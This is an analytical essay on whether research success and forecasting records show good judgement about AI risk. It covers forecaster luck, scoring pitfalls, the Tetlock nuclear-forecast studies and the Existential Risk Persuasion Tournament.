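The longest part of the list is knowledge from outside research:

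- what future AI systems will be able to do, and how they will behave;
- the economic and political conditions in which companies will build them, including whether a government will start something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs;
- which safety measures companies and governments will accept, and how large an "alignment tax" they will pay, meaning the extra cost of making a system safe;
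- which companies are likely to build human-level AI first, and whether being first will matter much;
- whether a catastrophe is more likely to come from loss of control, misuse, accidents or something else.

Nanda says that most researchers, including him, were not selected for this knowledge. An interpretability team hires people for their skill at interpretability. Some of them will also know a lot about Congress or the market for computer chips, but readers can't tell which ones from their papers.

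### What the list leaves out

The list omits choosing the question, although Nanda touches on it when he separates the ability to pursue an ambitious research goal from the ability to tell which goals will matter. Voss mentions the term "Type III error" for solving the wrong problem. For example, a safety team might correctly establish that its new tool catches 90% of a model's lies when the company actually needs to decide whether to build the model at all.

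People who see a problem the same way may not notice when they make this error. Voss describes research on the groups that advised American presidents. During the Korean War, the advisers apparently all saw the problem the same way, and no alternatives came up. In the Cuban missile crisis, advisers saw the problem differently and proposed different solutions. Two cases are weak evidence, but AI safety is a small field in which many people have read the same essays and worked in the same few places.

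A strategist must also work out what an action would cause, which is harder than predicting what will happen. Suppose that companies with large safety teams have fewer accidents. This pattern helps predict which companies will have accidents, but it doesn't show that hiring more safety staff would reduce a company's accidents. Careful companies may both hire larger safety teams and avoid risky products.

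The psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied this kind of reasoning by putting people in charge of Lohhausen, a simulated town where they could change taxes, housing and employment, among other things. Voss reports that participants tended to think in single chains of cause and effect, and so missed side effects. They also paid too little attention to how things develop over time, and had trouble with exponential growth. All three mistakes would be serious in thinking about AI, where the computing power used for training has grown exponentially and a policy may take years to have its main effect.

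Experience only partly protected people from such mistakes. In a similar simulation, participants spent twenty simulated years trying to improve life in Dagu, an invented North African country, and raise its population without letting it grow out of control. Some had lived in a developing country for six to eight years, and others were postgraduates about to work in one. The experienced group considered more factors and achieved more growth. But in both groups the population fell again during the last five years, even though participants could ask at any time how their measures were working.

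Third, research success does not show whether someone can predict how other people will respond. A model mostly stays the same while a researcher studies it, but companies and governments change their plans when they hear about a new policy or safety tool. A researcher could correctly predict that a tool will halve the chance of disaster each time a company releases a powerful model, yet fail to predict that companies will feel safe enough to release three times as many models. The expected number of disasters would then rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5.

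### Will interpretability reduce the risk from AI?

Nanda's audiences ask him a similar question. Splitting it into smaller questions makes it easier to see how much his research qualifies him to answer it.

| Sub-question | Does a record in interpretability research bear on it? |
|---|---|
| Can researchers reliably find out what today's models are computing? | Yes, directly |
| Will their methods still work on much more capable models? | Partly: it helps in judging the methods, less in judging what future models will be like |
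| Would the methods catch the failures that could lead to a catastrophe? | Partly: it helps with detection, less with knowing which failures matter |
| If the methods reveal a problem, will companies delay a release to fix it? | Hardly |
| Will the benefit survive the reactions of competitors and governments? | Hardly |
| Would the same people and money reduce the risk more in some other kind of work? | Only on one side of the comparison |

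A researcher at an AI company may know something about whether the company would delay a release. That knowledge comes from the job, and an equally good researcher at a university wouldn't have it.

Some made-up numbers show how much the non-technical questions matter. Suppose interpretability reduces the risk only if the answer to each of the first five questions is yes, and that someone gives these answers probabilities of 80%, 60%, 50%, 50% and 70%, each on the assumption that the earlier answers were yes. The chance that all five are yes is

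0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.084,

or about 8%. If brilliant research made the first answer certain, the total would rise only to 10.5%. But if the chance that companies would delay a release were 90% instead of 50%, the total would be about 15%, and if it were 10%, the total would be under 2%. The person best qualified to answer the first question could therefore be badly wrong about the whole.

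The calculation treats success as all or nothing, which is too strict. Imperfect tools might still catch some problems, and a company might fix a fault without delaying anything. Relaxing these assumptions would raise the total, but the total would still depend heavily on how companies behave.

### Where research experience does help

The reader of Nanda's post who works in AI policy also argued that interpretability is particularly poor training for strategy because its feedback is so good. The reader thought that slower fields, such as political science or research on AI's effects on society, train strategic thinking better. Nanda replied that interpretability does train some of the relevant skills, and asked how anyone could tell who was good in a field where nobody finds out who was right.

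Clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts work for years with slow or unclear feedback, and Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists both among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly. Experience of working with poor feedback is therefore not enough to make people good at it. But fields with slow feedback can teach people about institutions, and the political scientists Voss studied had learned to analyse a problem before trying to solve it, even when it concerned a country they didn't study. People can also learn from cases that have already ended. The fire commanders Klein studied learned partly from fires they had only talked about or imagined, and a student of arms control can examine dozens of finished negotiations. A background in such a field is a stronger reason to expect better-informed arguments than to expect correct conclusions.

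Some research habits do carry over to unfamiliar problems. Schunn and Anderson asked four psychologists who studied memory, six social or developmental psychologists, and 30 undergraduates to design experiments on a puzzle about memory, with a computer supplying realistic results. The social and developmental psychologists were as good as the memory researchers at general skills, such as relating an experiment to the theories it was meant to test. The undergraduates were much worse, and more than a third of them judged at least one theory purely on personal opinion, which none of the psychologists did.

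But the memory researchers were the only group to do well on skills that required knowledge of memory, and all four of them correctly rejected a false theory that many of the others failed to reject. Schraagen, in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, also found that experts kept a structured approach when a problem in their own discipline was unfamiliar. Participants in that study designed a taste test for cola, and Schunn and Anderson report that psychologists from other areas produced designs that were logical but unlikely to work in practice. These results support some transfer of skill from one kind of task to another, but the samples were small and the participants stayed within psychology. Neither experiment tested whether people could choose a good research question.

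Nanda is right to give extra weight to repeated ground-breaking research, because opening up a new line of work requires choosing a question well. That choice resembles a strategic one, since it may take years to produce results and most colleagues may think it a mistake. If one bold direction in ten succeeds by chance, a researcher has a one in 1,000 chance of picking three successful ones by luck. In a field of 3,000 people who each make three such choices, about three would do so, and they would probably be famous. Such a record is still the best evidence of strategic judgement that research can offer, but it mainly shows a sense of which scientific problems can be solved, not whether the person understands how a company or a parliament will use the answer.

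Technical knowledge has a more modest use in ruling out plans that can't work. Suppose a politician proposes that inspectors read an AI model's source code to find out what the model is trying to do. An AI researcher can point out that the code mostly describes how to run the model, while its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. That could prevent a useless law. But someone still has to choose among the remaining plans, and the reasons for choosing may be mostly political or economic. A strategist with no research record can also rule out unworkable plans by asking a researcher, as Nanda's own list allows.

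## How can someone have a good forecasting record without good judgement?

A forecasting record includes the misses that a list of papers leaves out, but someone can still get an excellent record through luck, the choice of questions, or how the answers are graded. When an event is very rare, a forecaster who is wrong about the risk can score better for decades than one who is right.

### Luck among many forecasters

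Suppose 1,000 people predict ten yes-or-no events by tossing coins. On average, about one will get all ten right and about ten will get nine right. A journalist looking for the best forecaster will probably choose someone with a perfect or near-perfect record and overlook the other 990 or so.

Even when some forecasters are more accurate than others, luck can decide who comes top. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ran from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random, and this amount ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points across contestants. In pairwise comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually did better. For example, a contestant with 10-point errors beat one with 20-point errors 92% of the time. But the winner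 of the whole tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

Someone without good judgement can get a good forecasting record by luck. Near-perfect forecasters give almost the same answers, so they get almost the same score. Less accurate forecasters give more varied answers, and a few of them happen to err in the right direction on most questions. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster gets a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of exactly 0.25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% scores 0.16 on a question when the error is in the lucky direction and 0.36 when it isn't, or 0.26 on average. Over 100 questions, this person has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, so in a large tournament several such people are likely to do so.

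The result is weaker when no contestant is close to perfect. When Aldous assumed that even the best contestants miss by 15 points, better forecasters were more likely to win than worse ones, though their advantage was smaller than one might guess. He also assumed that contestants err independently, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes.

Luck matters less in longer records. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that a forecaster who is off by 10 points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, but only 2% over 400. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, won his department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup with rough calculations. He beat his head of department, who had been copying the bookmakers' odds, by 0.002. His rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of about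 0.02 for us to be nearly certain that he was the best forecaster, so he concludes that he was probably lucky.

MacKay also stopped submitting his real estimates near the end, and gave more cautious ones to protect his lead. If only first place matters, contestants who are behind have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate their estimates. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found this incentive in tournaments on Metaculus, a popular forecasting website, that paid prizes to the top few.

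The best check on luck is whether a forecaster does well again in a second tournament, and the superforecasters did. Many people known for good calls about AI have never entered a tournament. They made their predictions in blog posts and interviews, and nobody has counted how many others made equally confident predictions that failed.

### Ten forecasts that depend on one trend

Suppose that in January someone gives AI systems a 90% chance of passing each of ten benchmarks by December. Benchmarks are standard tests of what AI can do, and progress on one tends to come with progress on the others. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, the systems may pass all ten, and the forecaster's Brier score will be an excellent 0.01. If progress stalls and they pass none, it will be 0.81. A forecaster who merely guessed that progress would continue could have an even chance of scoring 0.01. Someone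 guessing the outcomes of ten unrelated events, each with even odds, would get them all right about once in 1,000 attempts.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes how a forecaster could get a high score by gambling on one event that affects many questions. Suppose forecasters in 2023 are asked about American politics in 2025, and the 2024 presidential election looks like a coin toss. A careful forecaster allows for both results on every question, while a gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate had already won. The gambler does very badly half the time, but otherwise gets a score that the careful forecaster can hardly match.

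The size of the problem is easy to calculate. If σ² is the variance of the score on one question and ρ is the correlation between the scores on any two, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of the average over n questions as

(σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The n questions are therefore worth n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones.

| Correlation between questions | What 10 questions are worth | What 100 questions are worth |
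|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, 100 of them provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. A question about something unrelated therefore adds much more evidence than another question about the same trend, which adds hardly any.

Ordinary scoring ignores correlations between questions. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that if organisers replace one event with two that always happen together, that event counts for more in a forecaster's total. The statistical tests in *ForecastBench* (2024) also treat questions as independent, which could make differences between forecasters look more certain than they are, although the benchmark's wide range of topics should reduce this problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which concerns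 tests of AI models with groups of related questions, reports that accounting for the groups made the margin of error up to three times as large.

### Choosing, wording and marking the questions

A person can also get a good score by answering easy questions. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. In a desert town where it rains one day in ten, someone who always says 10% gets a better score of 0.09. Neither can tell which days will be rainy. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions. Comparison is even harder when forecasters choose their own questions, as most commentators on AI do.

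Vague wording lets forecasters decide afterwards what they meant. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five different definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Suppose someone predicts human-level AGI by the end of 2027, and by then AI systems meet two of the five definitions. The forecaster can claim success by citing those two, even if a critic objects that the systems don't meet the other three.

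Forecasters who score their own predictions can also leave out the failures. If a writer makes 40 bold predictions and each has a one in four chance of coming true, about ten will. If the writer lists only those ten in a new book, the list will be accurate but very misleading. Sempere quotes Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of people who had made long-range predictions. Luu found that poor predictors often picked out a few successes, or predictions that "vaguely sounded similar" to one, and used them to sell their next predictions. The more accurate predictors tended to know their subject deeply and to have learned from past mistakes.

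### When a famous success is a bad sign

The public often judges forecasters by one spectacular success, such as predicting a financial crash. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study management and judgement, tested whether forecasters with such a success are better at forecasting in general. They used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

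In the survey, about 50 economists predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), Denrell and Fang used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. Then they compared each economist's overall accuracy with how often that economist had correctly predicted an extreme outcome.

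The economists who correctly predicted more extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The one who predicted the most, six, had by far the worst record. In an interview reprinted as *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), Denrell says that this economist's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. He also describes Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists who predicted high inflation when most expected it to be low. Sohn had visited a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans, and inferred that people had money to spend. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

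A habit of making extreme forecasts is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose inflation is 2% in 19 years out of 20 and 5% in the other. A cautious forecaster who says 2% every year misses once, by 3 points, for an average miss of 0.15 points. A bold forecaster says 5% in five of the years, including the right one, and 2% in the rest. The bold forecaster predicts the high inflation that everyone else missed, but is wrong by 3 points in four other years, for an average miss of 0.6 points. The cautious forecaster could never have had the famous success, because it required an extreme forecast. Fang gives a similar explanation in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, which is that people who overreact to what they see make more extreme forecasts.

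Judging forecasters only on disasters makes the bold forecaster look even better. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated one forecaster who made the best possible prediction each time and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to that prediction. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But on roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was only 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the good forecaster.

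*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that anyone who expects to be judged only after disasters has a reason to exaggerate the risk. The penalty for not warning can be severe. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists to prison for failing to warn the public, though they were later acquitted. A commentator who predicts an AI disaster every year risks much less, and would become famous if one happened.

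Bold forecasts aren't always a sign of poor judgement. In the inflation example, forecasting 5% avoids a 3-point error when it is right and makes one when it is wrong, so a bold forecaster who is right more than half the time will beat the cautious one. Extreme forecasts can also do well when most other people are making the same mistake. The median AI researcher expected a famous mathematics problem to remain unsolved until about 2054, so someone who said 2027 would have sounded extreme and been much closer. Denrell and Fang's findings may also apply less well to AI, because they studied about 50 economists over three years, and a consensus about next year's inflation is probably more reliable than one about a new technology.

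Denrell goes further and says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. That is too strong as a general rule, because it depends on how many bold predictions the person made. But Denrell's point does weaken Nanda's case for crediting people whose positions Nanda once thought ridiculous and later accepted. Being right about two such positions is impressive if the person held three, but not if they held thirty. To tell the difference, Nanda would need to know about the positions he still thinks are ridiculous, which are easier to forget.

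One can also look at the reasons for a forecast. FT Alphaville defends the economist Nouriel Roubini, who warned in 2006 that a collapse in housing would spread through the financial system. He explained how the parts of the system depended on one another, which would have been useful even if the recession had turned out milder. The jeans maker's order book explains much less about inflation.

### Ten quiet years

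Rare events cause a different problem, because the wrong forecast usually gets the better score. Sempere asks readers to imagine a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe. If that is the chance each year, and the years are independent, the chance of ten years without one is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

After those ten years, a forecaster who said 0% every time has a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who said 2%, the true probability, has a score of 0.0004. The 0% forecaster has a 36% chance of still being ahead after 50 years.

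If the catastrophe comes in the tenth year, the 0% forecaster's score becomes 0.1 and the other's about 0.096. The better forecaster now has a slightly better score, but too late for anyone who relied on the 0% forecast. Some tournaments instead use a logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that happens, but it also favours the 0% forecaster until the catastrophe comes.

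The ten quiet years are only slight evidence for the 0% forecast. They were certain if the risk was zero and 82% likely if it was 2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.2. This ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one claim over another, and a ratio of 1 means it favours neither.

Even a large disagreement takes a long time to settle. Suppose one person puts the risk of a disaster at 1% per trial and another puts it at 10%. A trial without a disaster has a probability of 0.99 on the first view and 0.90 on the second, so it favours the first by 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. After 25 independent quiet trials the likelihood ratio is

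1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8.

| Quiet trials | Likelihood ratio in favour of 1% over 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 117 |

A single disaster would favour the 10% view by a factor of ten, almost cancelling the 25 quiet trials. Smaller risks take even more trials to tell apart. Reaching the same ratio of 10.8 between risks of 0.1% and 1% takes more than 260 quiet trials.

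Rocket engineers can collect this kind of evidence by launching the same rocket repeatedly. Nobody can do the same for human extinction, which can happen only once. Years without an AI catastrophe are a poor substitute for repeated launches because AI systems keep changing. A year without a catastrophe in 2023 is little evidence about the risk from much more capable systems in 2035.

### Are extinction probabilities any use to governments?

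The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these problems make AI extinction probabilities unfit for use in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can use past cases, as insurers do with the accident records of thousands of similar drivers. They can combine past cases with a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids using the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts. Otherwise, they have to ask people to trust their judgement.

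Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable past cases and no adequate theory for estimating the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but we can't tell from either comparison whether people will lose control of a highly capable AI. That leaves personal judgement, and the usual reason to trust someone's judgement is their forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill with elections has so little to do with aliens.

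Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating tiny risks. In their example, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, but G never says less than 1%. G might say 1% about a one-in-a-million risk, which is 10,000 times too high. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would get the better Brier score, or about 100 million with the logarithmic score.

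Those numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. The number needed then falls to roughly 100,000 with either score. That is still far more than the few hundred questions a person might answer in a tournament, so the conclusion holds. But it applies to underestimates as well. Narayanan and Kapoor use their example to argue that estimates of AI risk may be far too high, while in Sempere's example the forecaster with the better record has put the risk too low.

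Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing policy on these forecasts partly for political reasons. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's good record isn't such a reason. If a government wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it has to justify the loss to people who would benefit from those models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts. They want governments to choose policies that make sense under a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

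The usual reply is that a government still has to decide, and any decision involves an assumption about the risk. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Comparing costs alone, the measure is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the measure on those grounds is treating the risk as lower than that, even if nobody has written down a number.

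This reply works better for some decisions than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both figures are above the 0.1% threshold for the $1 billion measure, so someone deciding on it wouldn't need to know which group was right. If the measure cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and the choice would depend on which group was right, which nobody can settle. The threshold falls as the assumed loss grows, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who treat extinction as an almost infinite loss can use a tiny probability to justify nearly any policy.

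A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also a forecast about an event with no precedent. They answer part of this objection by putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a view about how governments should treat citizens, and someone could accept it and still think the risk is high.

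Forecasters can also predict events on the way to a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. But a milestone that is easy to score may not matter much. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought this definition had little to do with policy. Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions about a vague idea, so that less depends on any one definition.

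Milestones closer to the danger would be more useful. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, and a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2040 if that happens. Together these imply a 3% chance of a catastrophe that begins this way. In 2030 people could score the first forecast, and over many similar questions they could learn how well the forecaster judges such events. But the 10% would remain almost as hard to check as before.

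Sempere still thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with other ways of thinking about the future of AI, such as books about superintelligence, think-tank reports and online debate. He thinks replacing it with scenario planning could be worse. In scenario planning, people prepare for several imagined futures, but they may have no way of noticing that none of them is coming true.

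## Do accurate short-range forecasters judge long-range risks better?

A good forecasting record can come from luck, but luck can't easily explain why the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters stayed accurate from one year to the next. If luck alone had put the 60 members of its elite teams in the top 2%, only about one of them would have finished there again the next year.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that superforecasters' combined forecasts were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.146, about 25% lower than the regular forecasters' 0.195. It puts superforecasters at about 1.5% of a pool of volunteers, so they were outperforming people who liked forecasting enough to sign up.

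This is good evidence of skill at a particular kind of question, such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* notes that most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. A question asked in 2022 about the year 2100 looks 78 years ahead.

Some of the superforecasters' habits, such as starting from a base rate, should help at any range. But a base rate is most useful when the world stays much the same, as it usually does over six months but may not by 2100. Forecasters also get no feedback at that range, since nobody has ever learned the result of their own 78-year forecast.

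### Learning from old forecasts

One way to test whether long-range forecasting works is to score predictions people made decades ago. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that relies on forecasts when it makes grants, tried this with predictions made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it could learn very little from them.

Many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. One from 1967 predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that could have settled it gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

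Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities either, so nobody could judge their calibration. There was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether they had been difficult. As far as the reviewer could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies had gone back to check the forecasts.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

Philip Tetlock collected some long-range forecasts that avoided most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his research on political experts, he asked small groups for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts could be scored in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

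Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, including disputes between Russia and Ukraine and between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for five of the 42 nuclear questions and nine of the 40 border questions.

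Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly better than the other participants at forecasting which countries would acquire them, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring the weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. But specialists in border conflicts had no advantage on borders, where they scored 0.097 and the others 0.092.

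Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators, give the average 25-year forecasts for individual countries:

| Country | Nuclear specialists | Others | Declared nuclear power by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
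| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

They also measured the chance that a randomly chosen country that went nuclear had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen country that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the others fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, where specialist knowledge had given no advantage even at five years, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

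Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, thinks the difference comes from how regular the causes are. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs the money and technology, and its leaders have to think the weapons are worth the sanctions. Someone who has studied these conditions can look for them in one country after another. But borders change in many different ways, so a person who knows a lot about Spain may know little about Sudan.

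If Treisman is right, some parts of the AI question should be much more predictable than others. Computing power has grown fairly regularly for decades, and specialists may be able to forecast it a long way ahead. How governments will react to a highly capable AI is probably more like the border questions.

The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its faults. Participants spent about a minute on each country, the questions were fairly easy, and the period was calm. Participants also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. This scale can't distinguish an estimate of 0.4% from one of 3%, a difference that is very important in the debate about AI.

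The study also compared specialists with non-specialists, rather than people with good and bad forecasting records. But the group that was more accurate about nuclear weapons at five years was also more accurate at 25 years, which is some evidence that a short-range lead can last within the same subject. The study didn't test whether a short-range record in one subject predicts long-range accuracy in another.

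### A century of nuclear war forecasts

In 1997 Tetlock also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within periods of up to 100 years. These forecasts are more like forecasts about AI, because they concern a possible catastrophe and many haven't resolved.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
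| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

By 2022 the specialists had scored better, because they had given lower probabilities to a war that did not happen. But their forecasts for 50 and 100 years were almost the same as everyone else's. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who forecast better does not help narrow down the risk of nuclear war by 2097.

The specialists' forecasts did fit together better. If the chance of a war is f each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in T years is

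1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A constant 1% annual risk adds up to about 63% over a century. If the annual risk stayed constant, the specialists' 11% for 25 years would imply 1 − 0.89⁴ ≈ 37% for 100 years, and they said 40%. The others' 18% would imply 1 − 0.82⁴ ≈ 55%, but they said 42%. This consistency check is rough, because it uses group averages and the risk may not be constant, but readers can do it now without waiting until 2097.

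The specialists' lead also depended on a single event not happening. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have had a Brier score of 0.85 on these questions and the others 0.73. The specialists would then have had the worse record, even though everyone's reasoning in 1997 would have been the same.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

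The largest attempt to compare short-range accuracy with views on long-range risk began in June 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over about four months, the participants forecast the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions.

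The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the two kinds of team so that superforecasters and experts could argue. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

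Paying people for accuracy on long-range questions was difficult because a prize due in 2100 is too distant to motivate them. In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger explains that the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on the short-range questions. For the long-range ones, they asked people for their own view and also rewarded them for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people rewarded for matching superforecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. But that experiment used short-range questions, on which superforecasters are known to be good. On extinction, the superforecasters and experts could be wrong, and people would still be rewarded for predicting their answers.

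The two groups ended far apart. These are their median forecasts for 2100, with "catastrophe" meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.07% |

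Both groups put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. The groups agreed where they could estimate a frequency from the past and disagreed where they had to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction.

The choice between these groups can change practical conclusions. Clancy asked whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers, and according to Rodriguez and Harris's episode, the answer depended heavily on whose forecasts he used. Karger suggests running such a calculation with both groups' forecasts. If the conclusion stays the same, it doesn't matter which group one trusts, and if it changes, one should be much less sure of it.

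### Why so few people changed their minds

At the start of the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap had narrowed, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

Even this small change may not reflect persuasion. Karger points out that people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time, which could have reassured the experts. The change could also reflect dropout, since the experts who stayed may have differed from those who left. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters.

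Karger followed the debates as they happened and found their quality very uneven. In one kind of exchange, an expert would base a forecast on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinions, not evidence. They disagreed about whether to defer to Ord and said little to each other about AI.

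Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another reason for the stalemate. People may look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

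That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if the worried participants were right. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it becomes far more capable should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how much other people worry is a mistake, but about people rather than AI.

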